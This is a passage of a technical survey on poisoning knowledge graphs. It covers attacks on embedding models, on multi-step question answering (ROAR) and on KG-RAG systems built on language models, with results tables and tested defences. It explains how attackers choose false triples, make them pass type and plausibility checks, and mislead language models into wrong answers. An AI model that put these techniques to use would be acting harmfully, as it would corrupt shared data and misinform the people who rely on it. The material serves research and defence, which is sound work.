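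Some attacks estimate each triple's influence without retraining, as CRIAGE does, but use methods from research on explaining predictions. One method compares triples by how the model represents them. DistMult, for instance, scores a triple by multiplying three vectors element by element and adding up the products. Before the addition, each triple has a list of products, and the attack treats triples with lists similar to the target's as influential. This comparison worked as well as influence functions, which approximate the effect of retraining but take more computation.

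The attacker turns an influential triple into one to add to the graph by keeping the entity it shares with the target and replacing the other entity with the one least similar to it. Suppose (Ana, citizen of, Portugal) matters most to the prediction that Ana was born in Lisbon. The entity least similar to Portugal is unlikely to be a country, so the attacker may well produce a triple such as (Ana, citizen of, Fado), which a type check rejects. The paper reports that its attacks caused a drop in MRR up to 62 per cent larger than the baselines did, but a later test casts doubt on how much of the total drop came from the attacks.

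### Mined rules in place of the model

*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) showed that an attacker can find influential triples using only the training graph, without any access to the model. The program AnyBURL mines rules from the graph for 100 seconds, and each attack then takes about a twentieth of a second.

The attacker looks for the most confident rule that predicts the target from recorded facts. One of the paper's examples is the nationality of Miyuki Sawashiro, a Japanese voice actor. The rule, which has a confidence of 0.76, is that people have the nationality of the country containing their birthplace. Here the prediction depends on two recorded facts, that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. The attacker deletes one of the two at random, or adds an altered copy of it.

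Betz and colleagues make the copy by swapping in a random entity, and they call the result a "senseless statement" about one of the target's entities. For the chosen fact (Tokyo, located in, Japan), the attacker replaces Tokyo, rejecting any replacement that already has a "located in" triple. This excludes most places and leaves people, films and the like, so a type check should stop many of the additions. The attacker uses the rules to find which true fact matters, but the false fact does not have to obey them.

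Betz and colleagues also found a fault in how the attribution paper measured damage. Its test removed known facts from the rankings, as usual, but used a shorter list of them after the attack than before, so some true answers counted as wrong answers ranked above the target. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the shorter list alone cut the MRR from 1.0 to 0.756, with no attack and no retraining. With the attack, the MRR was 0.619, so nearly two thirds of the apparent damage came from the shorter list.

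They corrected the test and reran all the attacks on 100 targets per setting, all of which the clean model had ranked first. They averaged five runs and, as a control, retrained the model on the unaltered graph. The table gives the MRR for their own attack and for this control.

| Graph | Model | Deletion: control | Deletion: attack | Addition: control | Addition: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
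| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.278 | 0.983 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.244 | 0.993 | 0.876 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.175 | 0.999 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.817 | 0.865 | 0.856 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.799 |

On FB15k-237, retraining alone lowered the targets' MRR by 13 to 18 points (in hundredths), and adding the false triple lowered it by at most three more. The targets had all ranked first in one training run, and another run from a different random start will rank some of them lower. Adding a single triple had a clear effect only on WN18RR, where it lowered the MRR by 11 or 12 points. Even so, the attack came first or second in 17 of the 24 comparisons with attacks that could read the model's vectors, so keeping a model secret offers little protection when the attacker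 has the training graph.

The mined rules also help explain the difference between the two graphs. In FB15k-237, other facts support Sawashiro's nationality, including that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor. Many WN18RR targets depend on a single fact. For example, WordNet records that "break" is a related form of "breakable", and the model predicts the reverse using a rule with a confidence of 0.92, so deleting that one triple removes the evidence. This dependence on reversed pairs may also be why the symmetry decoys did so much damage on WN18RR.

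*LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses a language model as the attacker. It divides earlier black-box attacks into influence-based and rule-based ones and tries to combine elements of both. The language model sees the facts around the target as a multiple-choice question and must pick the one that matters most and explain why. Because the model had trouble choosing from a long list, a filter first shortens it. To add a false fact, the attacker replaces one end of the chosen fact with an entity within three hops of the target. The paper reports better results than the strongest earlier black-box attack in most settings, along with readable explanations.

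### Added triples that break the rules

The attacks described so far target particular facts. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) uses mined rules to damage a model's predictions in general, when the attacker doesn't know which facts will be queried. To choose deletions, it takes the most confident rules for each relation and removes from the graph the triples that those rules correctly predict.

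The added triples deliberately go against the graph's reliable rules. For each relation, the attacker takes the ten rules with the lowest confidence and corrupts them further by replacing one relation in the "if" part. The attacker then applies the corrupted rules to the graph and adds a sample of the resulting triples. The paper's example is (James Cameron, born in, USA). Cameron was born in Canada, and the false triple supports the bad rule that people are born in the country where they studied.

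Types matter only when choosing the replacement relation. If the attacker replaced "located in" with "has job", the corrupted rule would need something that is both a city and a person, and it would produce no triples. The attacker therefore picks a relation that often occurs on the same entities as the old one. On WN18RR, adding triples from rules with a random replacement left DistMult's MRR at 39.9 per cent, about where it started, while a related replacement lowered it to 24.4 per cent. The procedure does not check the types of the finished triples, however, and the paper says that they should ideally have "minimal plausibility", so a plausibility check should catch many of them.

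The researchers compared these additions with random ones and with the composition attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which they adapted to use random training triples as targets and TransE as the model it reads. The table shows H@10 (%) on WN18RR after adding nearly 8,700 false triples, equal to a tenth of the training graph. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which build an entity's vector from those of its neighbours, and RNNLogic and NCRL learn rules and predict with them.

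| Model | No attack | Random additions | Composition attack | Corrupted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.9 | 47.1 | 48.9 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 47.7 |
| ComplEx | 55.8 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 52.4 |
| R-GCN | 42.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 42.7 |
| NCRL | 60.9 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 43.7 |

Corrupted rules hurt the two rule learners most and barely affected the two graph networks. In six of the seven models, triples that fit a composition did less general damage than triples that broke rules. The triples that fit had little effect on H@10 except in NCRL, though they lowered DistMult's MRR from 39.3 to 33.2. An attacker who wants to damage a whole model therefore does better with triples that break rules, but a validator that enforces the rules is more likely to reject them.

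### Well-typed chains that support a false fact

*MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack with the opposite purpose, which is to make the model predict one particular false fact but otherwise work normally. The attacker cannot see the model and must add only triples that make sense. The attacker inserts what You and colleagues call an indicative path, a short chain of triples that leads from the head of the false fact to its tail.

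Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure in their survey. The attacker uses an older method, the Path Ranking Algorithm, to find sequences of relations that could stand in for the relation in the false fact. Each sequence is a template with empty places for the entities in between. The attacker fills these places only with entities that fit the domain and range of the relations on both sides, using a gradient-based search to look for those that raise the false fact's score most. The survey wrongly says that the attacker in the decoy paper inserts the decoys, so its details on this attack deserve some caution.

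Such a chain could make the model predict a birthplace for Ana that the validators would reject outright. Suppose the attacker wants the model to return Madrid. In many graphs, people tend to come from the city where they went to school, so the template could be "attended" followed by "located in". The attacker adds (Ana, attended, a school in Madrid), and the graph already records the school's location. The new triple passes the type check because it links a person to a school. A mined rule about schools and birthplaces would now predict Madrid, but the graph has no birthplace for Ana, so under the partial completeness assumption the validator leaves her out and raises no flag.

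In the toy model, let "attended" and "located in" each be the step (0.5, 0), so that together they equal "born in". Madrid is at (2, 3), so the school belongs at (1.5, 3). Training on the new triple pulls Ana from (1, 1) towards (1, 3). When Ana reaches (1, 2.1), just over halfway, Madrid scores −0.9, Porto −1.0 and Lisbon −1.2, so the model ranks Madrid first.

A plausibility check could still stop this chain. The triple about the school scores −2.0 before the attack, as badly as Madrid itself. In TransE this is no accident. If the steps of a chain add up exactly to the target's relation, the errors in its links add up to the error in the conclusion, and a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths put together:

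‖Ana + born in − Madrid‖ ≤ ‖Ana + attended − school‖ + ‖school + located in − Madrid‖

The left-hand side is 2.0, so the two links must miss by a total of at least 2.0. A cut-off of −0.5 allows each link to miss by at most 0.5, so no school in the model can get both links past the check, and an attacker would need a chain of at least four links to reach Madrid. An attacker who can return after each retraining could get around this limit by moving Ana in stages. Another way around it is to invent a new school, which would have no vector for the check to score. This argument does not apply to DistMult and ComplEx, which don't use distances.

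You et al. reach a related conclusion from their own theory. When the attacker cannot see the model, the success rate depends on how plausible the triples in the chain are. This attacker therefore has reason to choose plausible triples, which are also more likely to pass a plausibility check. The check still rules out conclusions that only implausible links could support.

You et al. call an attack stealthy if the poisoned model keeps its normal performance and gives wrong answers only to certain queries. Such an attack would be hard to detect by monitoring the model's overall accuracy. A validator might still catch the added triples, though the type constraint should help them pass one that checks types.

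It is unclear how much that constraint reduces the attacks' success. You et al. tested six KGE models, but the success rates are missing from the abstract on both the publisher's website and their laboratory's. Sharma et al. call the rate high without giving a number. A search restricted to well-typed entities cannot find a higher-scoring chain than an unrestricted search over the same candidates. But the loss may be small if success against an unseen model depends on plausible links, because badly typed triples would usually score poorly anyway.

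### Obeying a rule and exploiting it

A false triple obeys the graph's rules as long as it doesn't contradict facts already in the graph. Attackers can exploit a rule by adding a false triple as a premise, from which the model infers a conclusion they could not have submitted directly. False chains of this kind can also mislead language models that answer from paths in a graph.

The attacker cannot control what the model infers from the added triples. When Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked TransE on WN18RR with compositions, the decoys rose in the rankings as intended, but so did the true target facts they were meant to displace, whose MRR increased from 0.36 to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues think the added triples strengthened the composition pattern, which WN18RR had lacked, and so improved predictions generally. The adapted composition attack similarly raised RNNLogic's H@10 on FB15k-237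 from 48.5 to 51.7 per cent.

In Ana's case, the false triple saying she went to school in Madrid may also raise the scores for her living in Madrid, speaking Spanish and being a citizen of Spain. A validator could use this to detect the attack by working out what a new triple implies and checking those conclusions too. It would have to apply two rules in a row, from school to birthplace and from birthplace to citizenship, to find a conflict with the recorded fact that Ana is Portuguese. AnyBURL, the rule learner in Betz and colleagues' attack, applies each rule only once when it makes predictions. A validator that followed the rules further could flag Ana's school, but it would also flag true triples about Portuguese children who went to school in Madrid.

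## An attack on multi-step questions over a cyber-threat graph

The attacks described so far change how a model fills one gap in one triple, but many questions need several triples at once. A security analyst might ask how to stop the malware that targets BusyBox, a set of tools on many small Linux devices, and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations), an attack on systems that answer such questions. An earlier version, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021), used partly different data and questions. The figures below come from the 2023 paper unless dated 2021.

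### Answering a question in vector space

A program could answer the BusyBox question by following recorded triples, but the work tends to grow exponentially with the size of the question, and one missing triple can keep the program from finding the answer. The systems that Xi and colleagues attacked use vectors instead. They have a vector for each entity, as a KGE model does, and a small neural network for each relation. The network takes an entity's vector and returns the position where the entities linked to it by that relation should lie, much as TransE does by adding a vector for the relation.

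For the BusyBox question, the system applies the "target-by" network to BusyBox and the "launch-by" network to DDoS. This gives two positions for the unknown malware, which another network merges into one. The system then applies the "mitigate-by" network to the merged position and returns the entities whose vectors are closest to the result. In the paper's example, the malware is Mirai and the remedy is to reset the device's credentials. The system doesn't have to identify Mirai, because each step passes only a position to the next.

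Training adjusts the vectors and networks until sample questions end up near their correct answers. Every question that starts from BusyBox uses the same BusyBox vector, so an attacker who moves that vector can affect all of them.

### From target vectors to false triples

The attacker chooses a question pattern, such as any question that asks how to mitigate a vulnerability in Google Chrome, and an answer for the system to return. The attacker has part of the graph and knows the type of model, but not its trained networks or training questions. The attacker therefore trains a substitute system on the partial graph.

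In the first stage, the attacker looks for vectors that would produce the chosen answer, by minimising this loss:

loss = average of D(q, chosen answer) over target questions + λ × average of D(q, right answer) over other questions

Here D(q, a) is the distance between the position the system reaches for question q and the vector of answer a. The weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes leaving other questions unaffected. The attacker moves only the vectors of Chrome and its neighbours, assuming that a few extra triples will barely affect distant entities.

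As in Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker then needs triples that will make training produce something close to these vectors. The second stage goes through every moved entity v, every relation r and every entity v′ outside the moved group. It keeps a candidate triple only if the graph already uses r between the categories of v and v′. For example, (DDoS, launch-by, BrickerBot) passes because malware launches attacks, although BrickerBot is known for permanently disabling devices rather than flooding servers. The attacker then scores the remaining candidates:

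fit(v, r, v′) = −(distance from v′ to the position that r's network gives for v)

The attacker adds the candidates with the highest fit, up to the budget. If r's network only added a step, as TransE does, the fit would be the plausibility score −‖v + r − v′‖. ROAR therefore picks triples that resemble the graph's own, in that their categories suit the relation and their plausibility scores are the best available when v is placed where the attacker wants it.

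ROAR's formula, unlike Zhang and colleagues', does not subtract a triple's present score, so it doesn't favour triples that currently look wrong. The table applies ROAR's formula to two possible positions for Ana, who starts at (1, 1) in the toy model.

| Intended position for Ana | Fit of Porto | Fit of Madrid | ROAR adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.9 | −1.0 | Porto |
| (1, 2.5) | −1.4 | −0.5 | Madrid |

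For the shorter move, Zhang and colleagues' formula chooses Madrid, while ROAR chooses Porto, which would pass a plausibility check. For the longer move, ROAR also chooses Madrid. The clean model scores ROAR's triples as plausible only when the attacker doesn't need to move a vector far.

### Results with 100 false triples

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on four graphs. The cyber-threat graph had 178,000 entities and 996,000 triples, drawn from public vulnerability reports, the US National Vulnerability Database and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. A medical graph had 85,000 entities and 5.6 million triples, and the other two were the familiar subsets of Freebase and WordNet. They attacked Query2Box, GQE and KG2E, which all date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show how current systems that answer with a language model would behave.

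The attacker could add up to 100 false triples for a whole class of questions, about 0.01 per cent of the cyber-threat graph. The attacker had 70 per cent of that graph and half of each of the others. The table shows H@5, the share of targeted questions for which the attacker's chosen answer ranked in the top five. For comparison, it also gives the better result from two attacks that Xi and colleagues adapted, one from Zhang and colleagues and one from Bhardwaj and colleagues.

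| Question asks for | Before | Adapted earlier attack | ROAR, false triples only | ROAR, false triples and bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Freebase entity | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| WordNet entity | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

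The last column shows results when the attacker also uses a second method, which doesn't change the graph. The attacker plants misleading evidence, such as an extra symptom in a piece of malware, so that the analyst adds a misleading condition to the question. The paper's headline success rate of over 0.97 comes from combining the two methods. The third column is the relevant one for false triples.

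Even there, a place in the top five is a lenient test. For treatment questions, false triples alone gave the chosen answer an MRR of 0.59, so it often ranked below first. The comparison with earlier attacks also slightly favours ROAR, because the adapted versions of those attacks only pulled the starting entity towards the chosen answer and didn't use the questions.

In a separate test, the attacker aimed only to push the right answer down the ranking. Planting 100 triples lowered its H@5 from 0.98 to 0.72 for vulnerability questions and from 0.67 to 0.33 for Freebase questions, but only from 0.78 to 0.68 for treatment questions. Xi and colleagues link the smaller drop for treatments to the structure of the medical graph, where each treatment connects to about 16 diagnoses on average.

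Scores on questions that didn't match the pattern hardly changed. MRR and H@5 fell by at most 0.05 with false triples alone and by up to 0.12 with the adapted attacks. These averages cover questions sampled from across the graph, so errors on other questions about Chrome could be larger.

ROAR's success depended heavily on what the attacker knew. On Freebase, knowing half the graph instead of all of it lowered H@5 by less than 0.15, but success dropped sharply once the attacker knew less than about 30 per cent. Using the wrong type of substitute model weakened the attack more. False triples then raised the chosen answer's H@5 by 0.14 instead of 0.50 for vulnerability questions, and by 0.15 instead of 0.35 for diagnoses. Xi and colleagues describe ROAR as transferring between models, which is truer of the versions with bait than of false triples alone.

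The attack was also less effective on questions with more conditions, because each condition moves the result back towards the right answer. In the combined attack, adding 200 false triples sometimes worked less well than adding fewer, perhaps because ROAR evaluates each triple separately and the triples can interfere with one another.

### Filtering out suspect triples

Xi and colleagues expected false triples to fit their surroundings badly, so they tried filtering them out. Their filter scores the fit of every triple in the graph, using the same formula as the attack's second stage, and deletes a fixed percentage with the lowest scores. They measured the filter's effect on ROAR and on questions that nobody had attacked. The table shows H@5 for the unattacked questions.

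| Share of triples removed | Vulnerability | Diagnosis | Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

When the filter removed 30 per cent of the triples instead of 10, the H@5 of ROAR's attack using only false triples fell by 0.23 on vulnerability questions. Accuracy on untargeted vulnerability questions fell by almost as much, 0.21. Without the filter, the attack had reached an H@5 of 0.55, so the harsher filter brought it down to about 0.32 or lower, compared with 0.05 before any attack.

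The trade-off is poor partly because false triples were rare. Removing 10 per cent of the cyber-threat graph means deleting nearly 100,000 triples to catch 100 false ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 the filter caught, and it doesn't compare the filter with deleting triples at random. Some of the fall in ROAR's success may therefore come from general damage to the model.

The filter also gives good scores to the kind of triples ROAR selects, because both rank triples by the distance between the position a relation's network gives and the vector of the entity at the other end. The scores differ only in the vectors they use. The attacker uses a substitute system and the intended positions, while the filter uses the real system.

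The order of training and filtering narrows that difference. In the 2021 version, Xi and colleagues trained the system on the whole graph, including the false triples, then scored and removed triples and trained again. The first round of training had therefore already moved the vectors to fit the false triples before the filter ran. Suppose training on the Madrid triple moves Ana all the way to (1, 2.5). Madrid then scores −0.5, and if somebody submits her true birthplace, Lisbon, it scores −1.6 and looks like the error. A validator could avoid this by scoring each new triple with a model trained before the triple arrived, but Xi and colleagues did not test one.

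ROAR's attacker did not know about the filter, and neither stage of the attack includes a term for avoiding it. The overlap between the two scores comes from the attack's design, not from adaptation to the filter. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the filter, could run ROAR unchanged, so ROAR's success against the filter is a minimum for what such an attacker could achieve. The attacker might also train the substitute system on the chosen triples, run the filter on it and replace any triples the filter would delete. The 2021 paper lists robustness to adaptive attacks among its open questions.

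The category test works like a type check built into the attack, and false triples that passed it still raised the chosen answer's H@5 by 0.35 to 0.76. Xi and colleagues did not run ROAR without the test, so their results don't show how much the test reduced the attack's success.

### Other defences and the 2021 results

The 2021 tests of the filter had removed at most 10 per cent of triples. Xi and colleagues called the gain in security marginal even at that level. Normal accuracy fell slightly on the cyber-threat graph (average density 8.7) and rose slightly on a drug graph (density 120.8). They concluded that such filtering may not suit sparse graphs.

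Another defense tested was to train the system on questions with misleading conditions added, paired with the right answers. This protects against such conditions but not against false triples on their own. It also lowered the quality of normal answers in the 2021 tests, by more than 0.19 on a measure of the top five answers for the cyber-threat graph.

Combining this training with a filter that removed only 1 per cent of triples worked better against false triples and bait together. On vulnerability questions, it reduced the attack's success by 0.26, while performance on other questions fell by 0.02. False triples alone had raised the chosen answer's scores by more than 0.5, and the defence reduced this by only 0.05, so the improvement came mostly from blocking the bait.

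The 2021 drug experiment is also a useful check on the headline results. The system had to name the relation between a drug and a disease or gene, and the attacker could add 400 false triples. On their own, these triples raised the share of questions in which the attacker's chosen relation ranked first from 0 to only 10 per cent for drug-disease questions, and from 4 to only 7 per cent for drug-gene questions.

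### What later work has done with ROAR

Xi and colleagues inserted triples directly into the graph. They noted that in practice an attacker may have to produce a report or a program from which the victim's software extracts those triples, and they left that step to future work. They argued that attackers could get triples into the graph this way because threat-intelligence graphs must take in new reports from open sources quickly.

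They also left open the case of an attacker who has no copy of the graph, but suggested that such an attacker could rebuild part of it by querying a public interface, one entity and relation at a time. Xi (2025), in *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us*, developed this idea into an attack that reconstructs private parts of a graph with over 94 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall, even when the interface removes private entities from its answers. The attack recovers the pattern of relations and the categories of entities, but not the entities' names. Xi argues that this is enough to help an attacker design false triples, and that adding noise to the answers is often a weak defence because the attacker can combine related queries.

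Other researchers have mostly used ROAR as a reference point. Sharma and colleagues classify it as an attack that relies on a substitute model. *RAG Safety* (2025), a study of poisoning in KG-RAG, claims that no earlier poisoning attack had targeted such systems, so it uses random edits as its baseline instead of ROAR.

*Oracle Poisoning* (2026), which concerns agents that query a graph directly, names ROAR as the closest prior work but wrongly describes it as lowering the accuracy of link prediction. Xi and colleagues designed ROAR to control the answers to multi-step questions. The paper's other distinction is sounder, because a direct query returns whatever triples the graph contains without comparing vectors, so a defence that repairs vectors can't protect such a query.

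## False reasoning paths in question answering with language models

The systems that Xi and colleagues attacked had to train on the false triples before the triples had any effect. In KG-RAG (retrieval-augmented generation from a knowledge graph), a language model answers from triples that a retrieval program fetches, without first training on them. A false triple can therefore do damage as soon as it enters the graph, provided that the program retrieves it and the language model relies on it.

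In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues tried to meet both conditions by adding a few triples. Their attacker can read the graph and add triples to it, but cannot change or delete existing ones, because many public graphs, including Wikidata, require extra permissions for that. The attacker knows which question to attack but not the right answer, and never sees the question-answering system, its prompts or its answers. Every added triple must use entities and relations already in the graph, since new ones would be easier to spot.

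### Building a path to a wrong answer

One test question asks, in effect, which language people speak in the country where Michelle Bachelet held office. Before the attack, a system called RoG linked Bachelet to Chile through the relation "nationality" and Chile to Spanish through a relation for spoken languages. The sequence of relations, without the entities, is called a relation path, and the attack uses such paths as templates for false chains.

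The attacker first asks GPT-4 for believable wrong answers, then matches them to entities in the graph with similar spellings until there are five. For Bachelet, the five were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. The answers have to be of the right type, because a model answering a question about a language will probably ignore a triple that contains a person instead. MaSS, by You and colleagues, uses the graph's type information to choose entities of the right type, while this attack relies on GPT-4's general knowledge. The procedure doesn't check that the five answers are wrong, so the attacker depends on GPT-4 to avoid correct ones, and about one in eight questions in one of the benchmarks has ten or more correct answers.

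A different language model, trained on paths through the graph, then proposes relation paths for the question. Its training uses questions with known answers. For each question q, the training program finds W\*, the set of shortest relation paths from the question's entity to the answer, and adjusts the model to maximise

(1 / |W\*|) × Σ log P(w | q), where P(w | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | r₁, q) × …

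Here w is one path in W\*, and r₁ and r₂ are its first two relations. The model learns to predict the path from a question to its answer one relation at a time. It can then predict a path for a new question without being given the answer, so an attacker who doesn't know the answer can use it. Zhao and colleagues used a public model of this kind, built on Llama 2.

The attacker follows each relation path through the graph to the last entity before the answer, and adds a triple from there to each wrong answer. The path from Bachelet leads to Chile, so the attacker adds triples such as (Chile, official language, Dutch). Only the last triple in each resulting path is false. The attacker can add up to four triples for each of the five wrong answers, or 20 per question.

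When the graph has no triples for the early part of a path, or too few to use up the budget, the attacker picks a random entity as a bridge. Suppose the question is which country Ana was born in, the path is "born in" followed by "located in", and the wrong answer is Spain. If the graph has no birthplace for Ana and the random bridge is Fado, the attacker adds (Ana, born in, Fado) and (Fado, located in, Spain).

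### Results on four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked all 1,628 test questions in WebQSP and all 3,531 in CWQ, two benchmarks built on Freebase. WebQSP questions need one or two steps through the graph, and about a fifth of CWQ questions need three or more. Each question comes with its own extract from Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples, so 20 false ones make up roughly 0.5 per cent.

The four systems retrieve evidence in different ways:

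- RoG uses a graph-trained language model to propose relation paths, follows them through the graph, and has the same model answer from the results.
- GCR lists the paths that start from the question's entity and has a small graph-trained model choose among them. A general-purpose language model then settles on the final answer.
- SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately for relevance and gives the best ones to a language model as text.
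- G-retriever picks entities and relations whose wording resembles the question, joins them into a connected piece of graph, and converts that piece into vectors for the language model.

For comparison, the researchers also made 20 random edits per question by copying triples about the question's entity and replacing the other entity in each with a random one.

Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the given answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that are given). Freebase lists five languages as answers to the Bachelet question. Before the attack, RoG answered only "Spanish", for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. After the attack, it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. Recall stayed the same, but precision dropped to 0.25 and F1 to 0.22.

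The table gives F1 in per cent. The last column is the share of questions for which the system ranked one of the attacker's five answers first. G-retriever has no CWQ results because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours.

| Benchmark | System | F1 before | F1 after random edits | F1 after attack | Attacker's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | RoG | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 42.75 |
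| WebQSP | GCR | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 14.43 |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 18.86 |
| WebQSP | G-retriever | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 15.01 |
| CWQ | RoG | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 | 43.19 |
| CWQ | GCR | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 | 19.09 |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 | 29.00 |

The attack did more damage than random edits in every row. Random edits probably did little because most changed relations that the question didn't ask about. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) reports a similar effect for planted errors that weren't designed as an attack. Most systems lost accuracy more gradually when the errors were spread across a question's whole graph than when they lay within two steps of the question's entities, because fewer of the spread-out errors fell on a path to an answer.

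As in Bachelet's case, the attack mostly added wrong answers alongside right ones. RoG's precision on WebQSP fell from 74.00 to 34.16, but its recall fell only from 76.06 to 63.86. Under the threat model, the attacker has the harder goal of keeping every right answer out of the output. The share of WebQSP questions on which RoG gave no right answer rose from 14 to 24 per cent, and for GCR it rose from 10 to 14 per cent. A user who reads a list of four languages, only one of them right, is still misinformed, but judging the attack by F1 overstates how close it came to its stated goal.

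### Why RoG suffered most

RoG lost 46 per cent of its F1 on WebQSP, while GCR lost 10 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR did better because a general-purpose model chooses its final answer, whereas RoG uses its graph-trained model. A separate test they ran is evidence against this explanation. When they kept RoG's retrieval but used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that GCR used, to write the answer, RoG still lost 36 per cent.

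Most of the difference must therefore come from what the two systems retrieve. RoG follows the relation paths that its graph-trained model proposes, and the attacker used that same public model to choose which paths to poison, so the false triples were placed where RoG was most likely to retrieve them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is still a black-box attack, because the attacker never observes the deployed system. That is true, but an attacker who knew nothing about the system would pick the same path model only by luck. Such an attacker could expect results closer to those for GCR, SubgraphRAG and G-retriever, which lost between 10 and 25 per cent of their F1.

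### Which false triples the models adopted

The researchers also traced the false triples through each stage of RoG and SubgraphRAG. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for more than 90 per cent of the attacked questions, but they adopted the false answers less often. SubgraphRAG, for instance, gave one of the attacker's answers on only about half of the CWQ questions for which it had retrieved a false triple. When a system adopted a false answer, false answers tended to make up a large part of its response. Adding more than four triples per wrong answer made the attack little more effective.

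The language models seem to have rejected some false triples because they had already learned the correct facts. For the Bachelet question, for example, RoG retrieved paths to Dutch and Portuguese but left both out of its answer. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a study of a defence in which graph owners plant false triples so that a stolen copy gives bad answers. When a film had a true and a false release year, the language model sometimes picked the true one, although its instructions were to use only the retrieved facts. The paper points out that a model would have no such memory of a company's private data. Freebase covers public facts, so the adoption rates on WebQSP and CWQ may understate the danger to a private graph.

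Zhao and colleagues also conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. They base this on the test that kept RoG's retrieval on WebQSP and changed the answering model. Hits@1 is the share of questions whose top-ranked answer is correct, and both losses are relative to the model's score before the attack.

| Answering model | F1 before | F1 after | F1 lost | Hits@1 lost |
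|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.00 | 22.78 | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.20 | 32.02 | 41% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.51 | 36.19 | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69 | 33.00 | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 37.31 | 39% | 47% |
| RoG's own model | 70.34 | 38.06 | 46% | 39% |

RoG's own model was the most accurate before the attack and lost the most F1, 32 points compared with 18 to 25 for the others. Relative to its starting score, though, its F1 loss was barely larger than that of Llama-2-7B-chat, the weakest model in the table, and its Hits@1 loss was smaller than GPT-4's. It still had the highest F1 of the six models after the attack. Zhao and colleagues call the differences in robustness marginal. The finding that better graph reasoners are misled more therefore holds when the loss is measured in F1 points, but not as a general rule. The newest model tested dates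 from March 2025, so we can't tell from these results how well current models would resist the attack.

### Would a validator have noticed?

Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as stealthy because it adds few triples, deletes none and introduces no new entities or relations. But they didn't run a validator or any other detector on the triples. They also didn't require the triples to fit the graph's types, arguing that an attacker who doesn't know the right answer can't practically enforce its type.

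The false triples that complete a genuine path would probably pass a type check, since a triple like (Chile, official language, Dutch) links a country to a language. A limit of one value per entity wouldn't stop this triple either, because a country can have several official languages.

A type check would, however, probably reject most triples built on random bridges. It would reject both (Ana, born in, Fado) and (Fado, located in, Spain). The paper doesn't report how many of the added triples came from this fallback, so we can't tell how much of the attack a type check would have removed. The attacker could easily avoid the check by choosing bridges of the right type, as in MaSS.

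A validator might do better by checking the added triples together. After the attack, the paths RoG retrieved for Bachelet gave Chile four new official languages and a new spoken one. Each addition looks ordinary, but so many at once are suspicious. The attacker could avoid this pattern by promoting a single wrong answer, but the language model would then be less likely to adopt a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues did run detectors, on false triples made to look even more normal. Some linked existing entities and had received high scores from a KGE model. The others involved invented entities, each named by a language model and given all the connections of a real entity. The researchers planted 252,145 such triples in MetaQA, a graph about films, and measured how many each detector found.

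| Check | Planted triples found |
|---|---|
| Unusual connection patterns (ODDBALL) | 4.1% |
| Consistency with neighbours (Node2Vec) | 3.3% |
| Both kinds of feature combined (SEKA) | 5.5% |
| Plausibility score from TransE, trained on the clean graph | 19.8% |

The TransE check scores each triple with a model that has never trained on the false ones, unlike Xi and colleagues' filter. It found several times as many planted triples as the other checks but missed four fifths of them. Of the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, the planted triples spoiled 94.7 per cent without the filter and 82.3 per cent with it. Wang and colleagues don't say how many true triples the filter removed.

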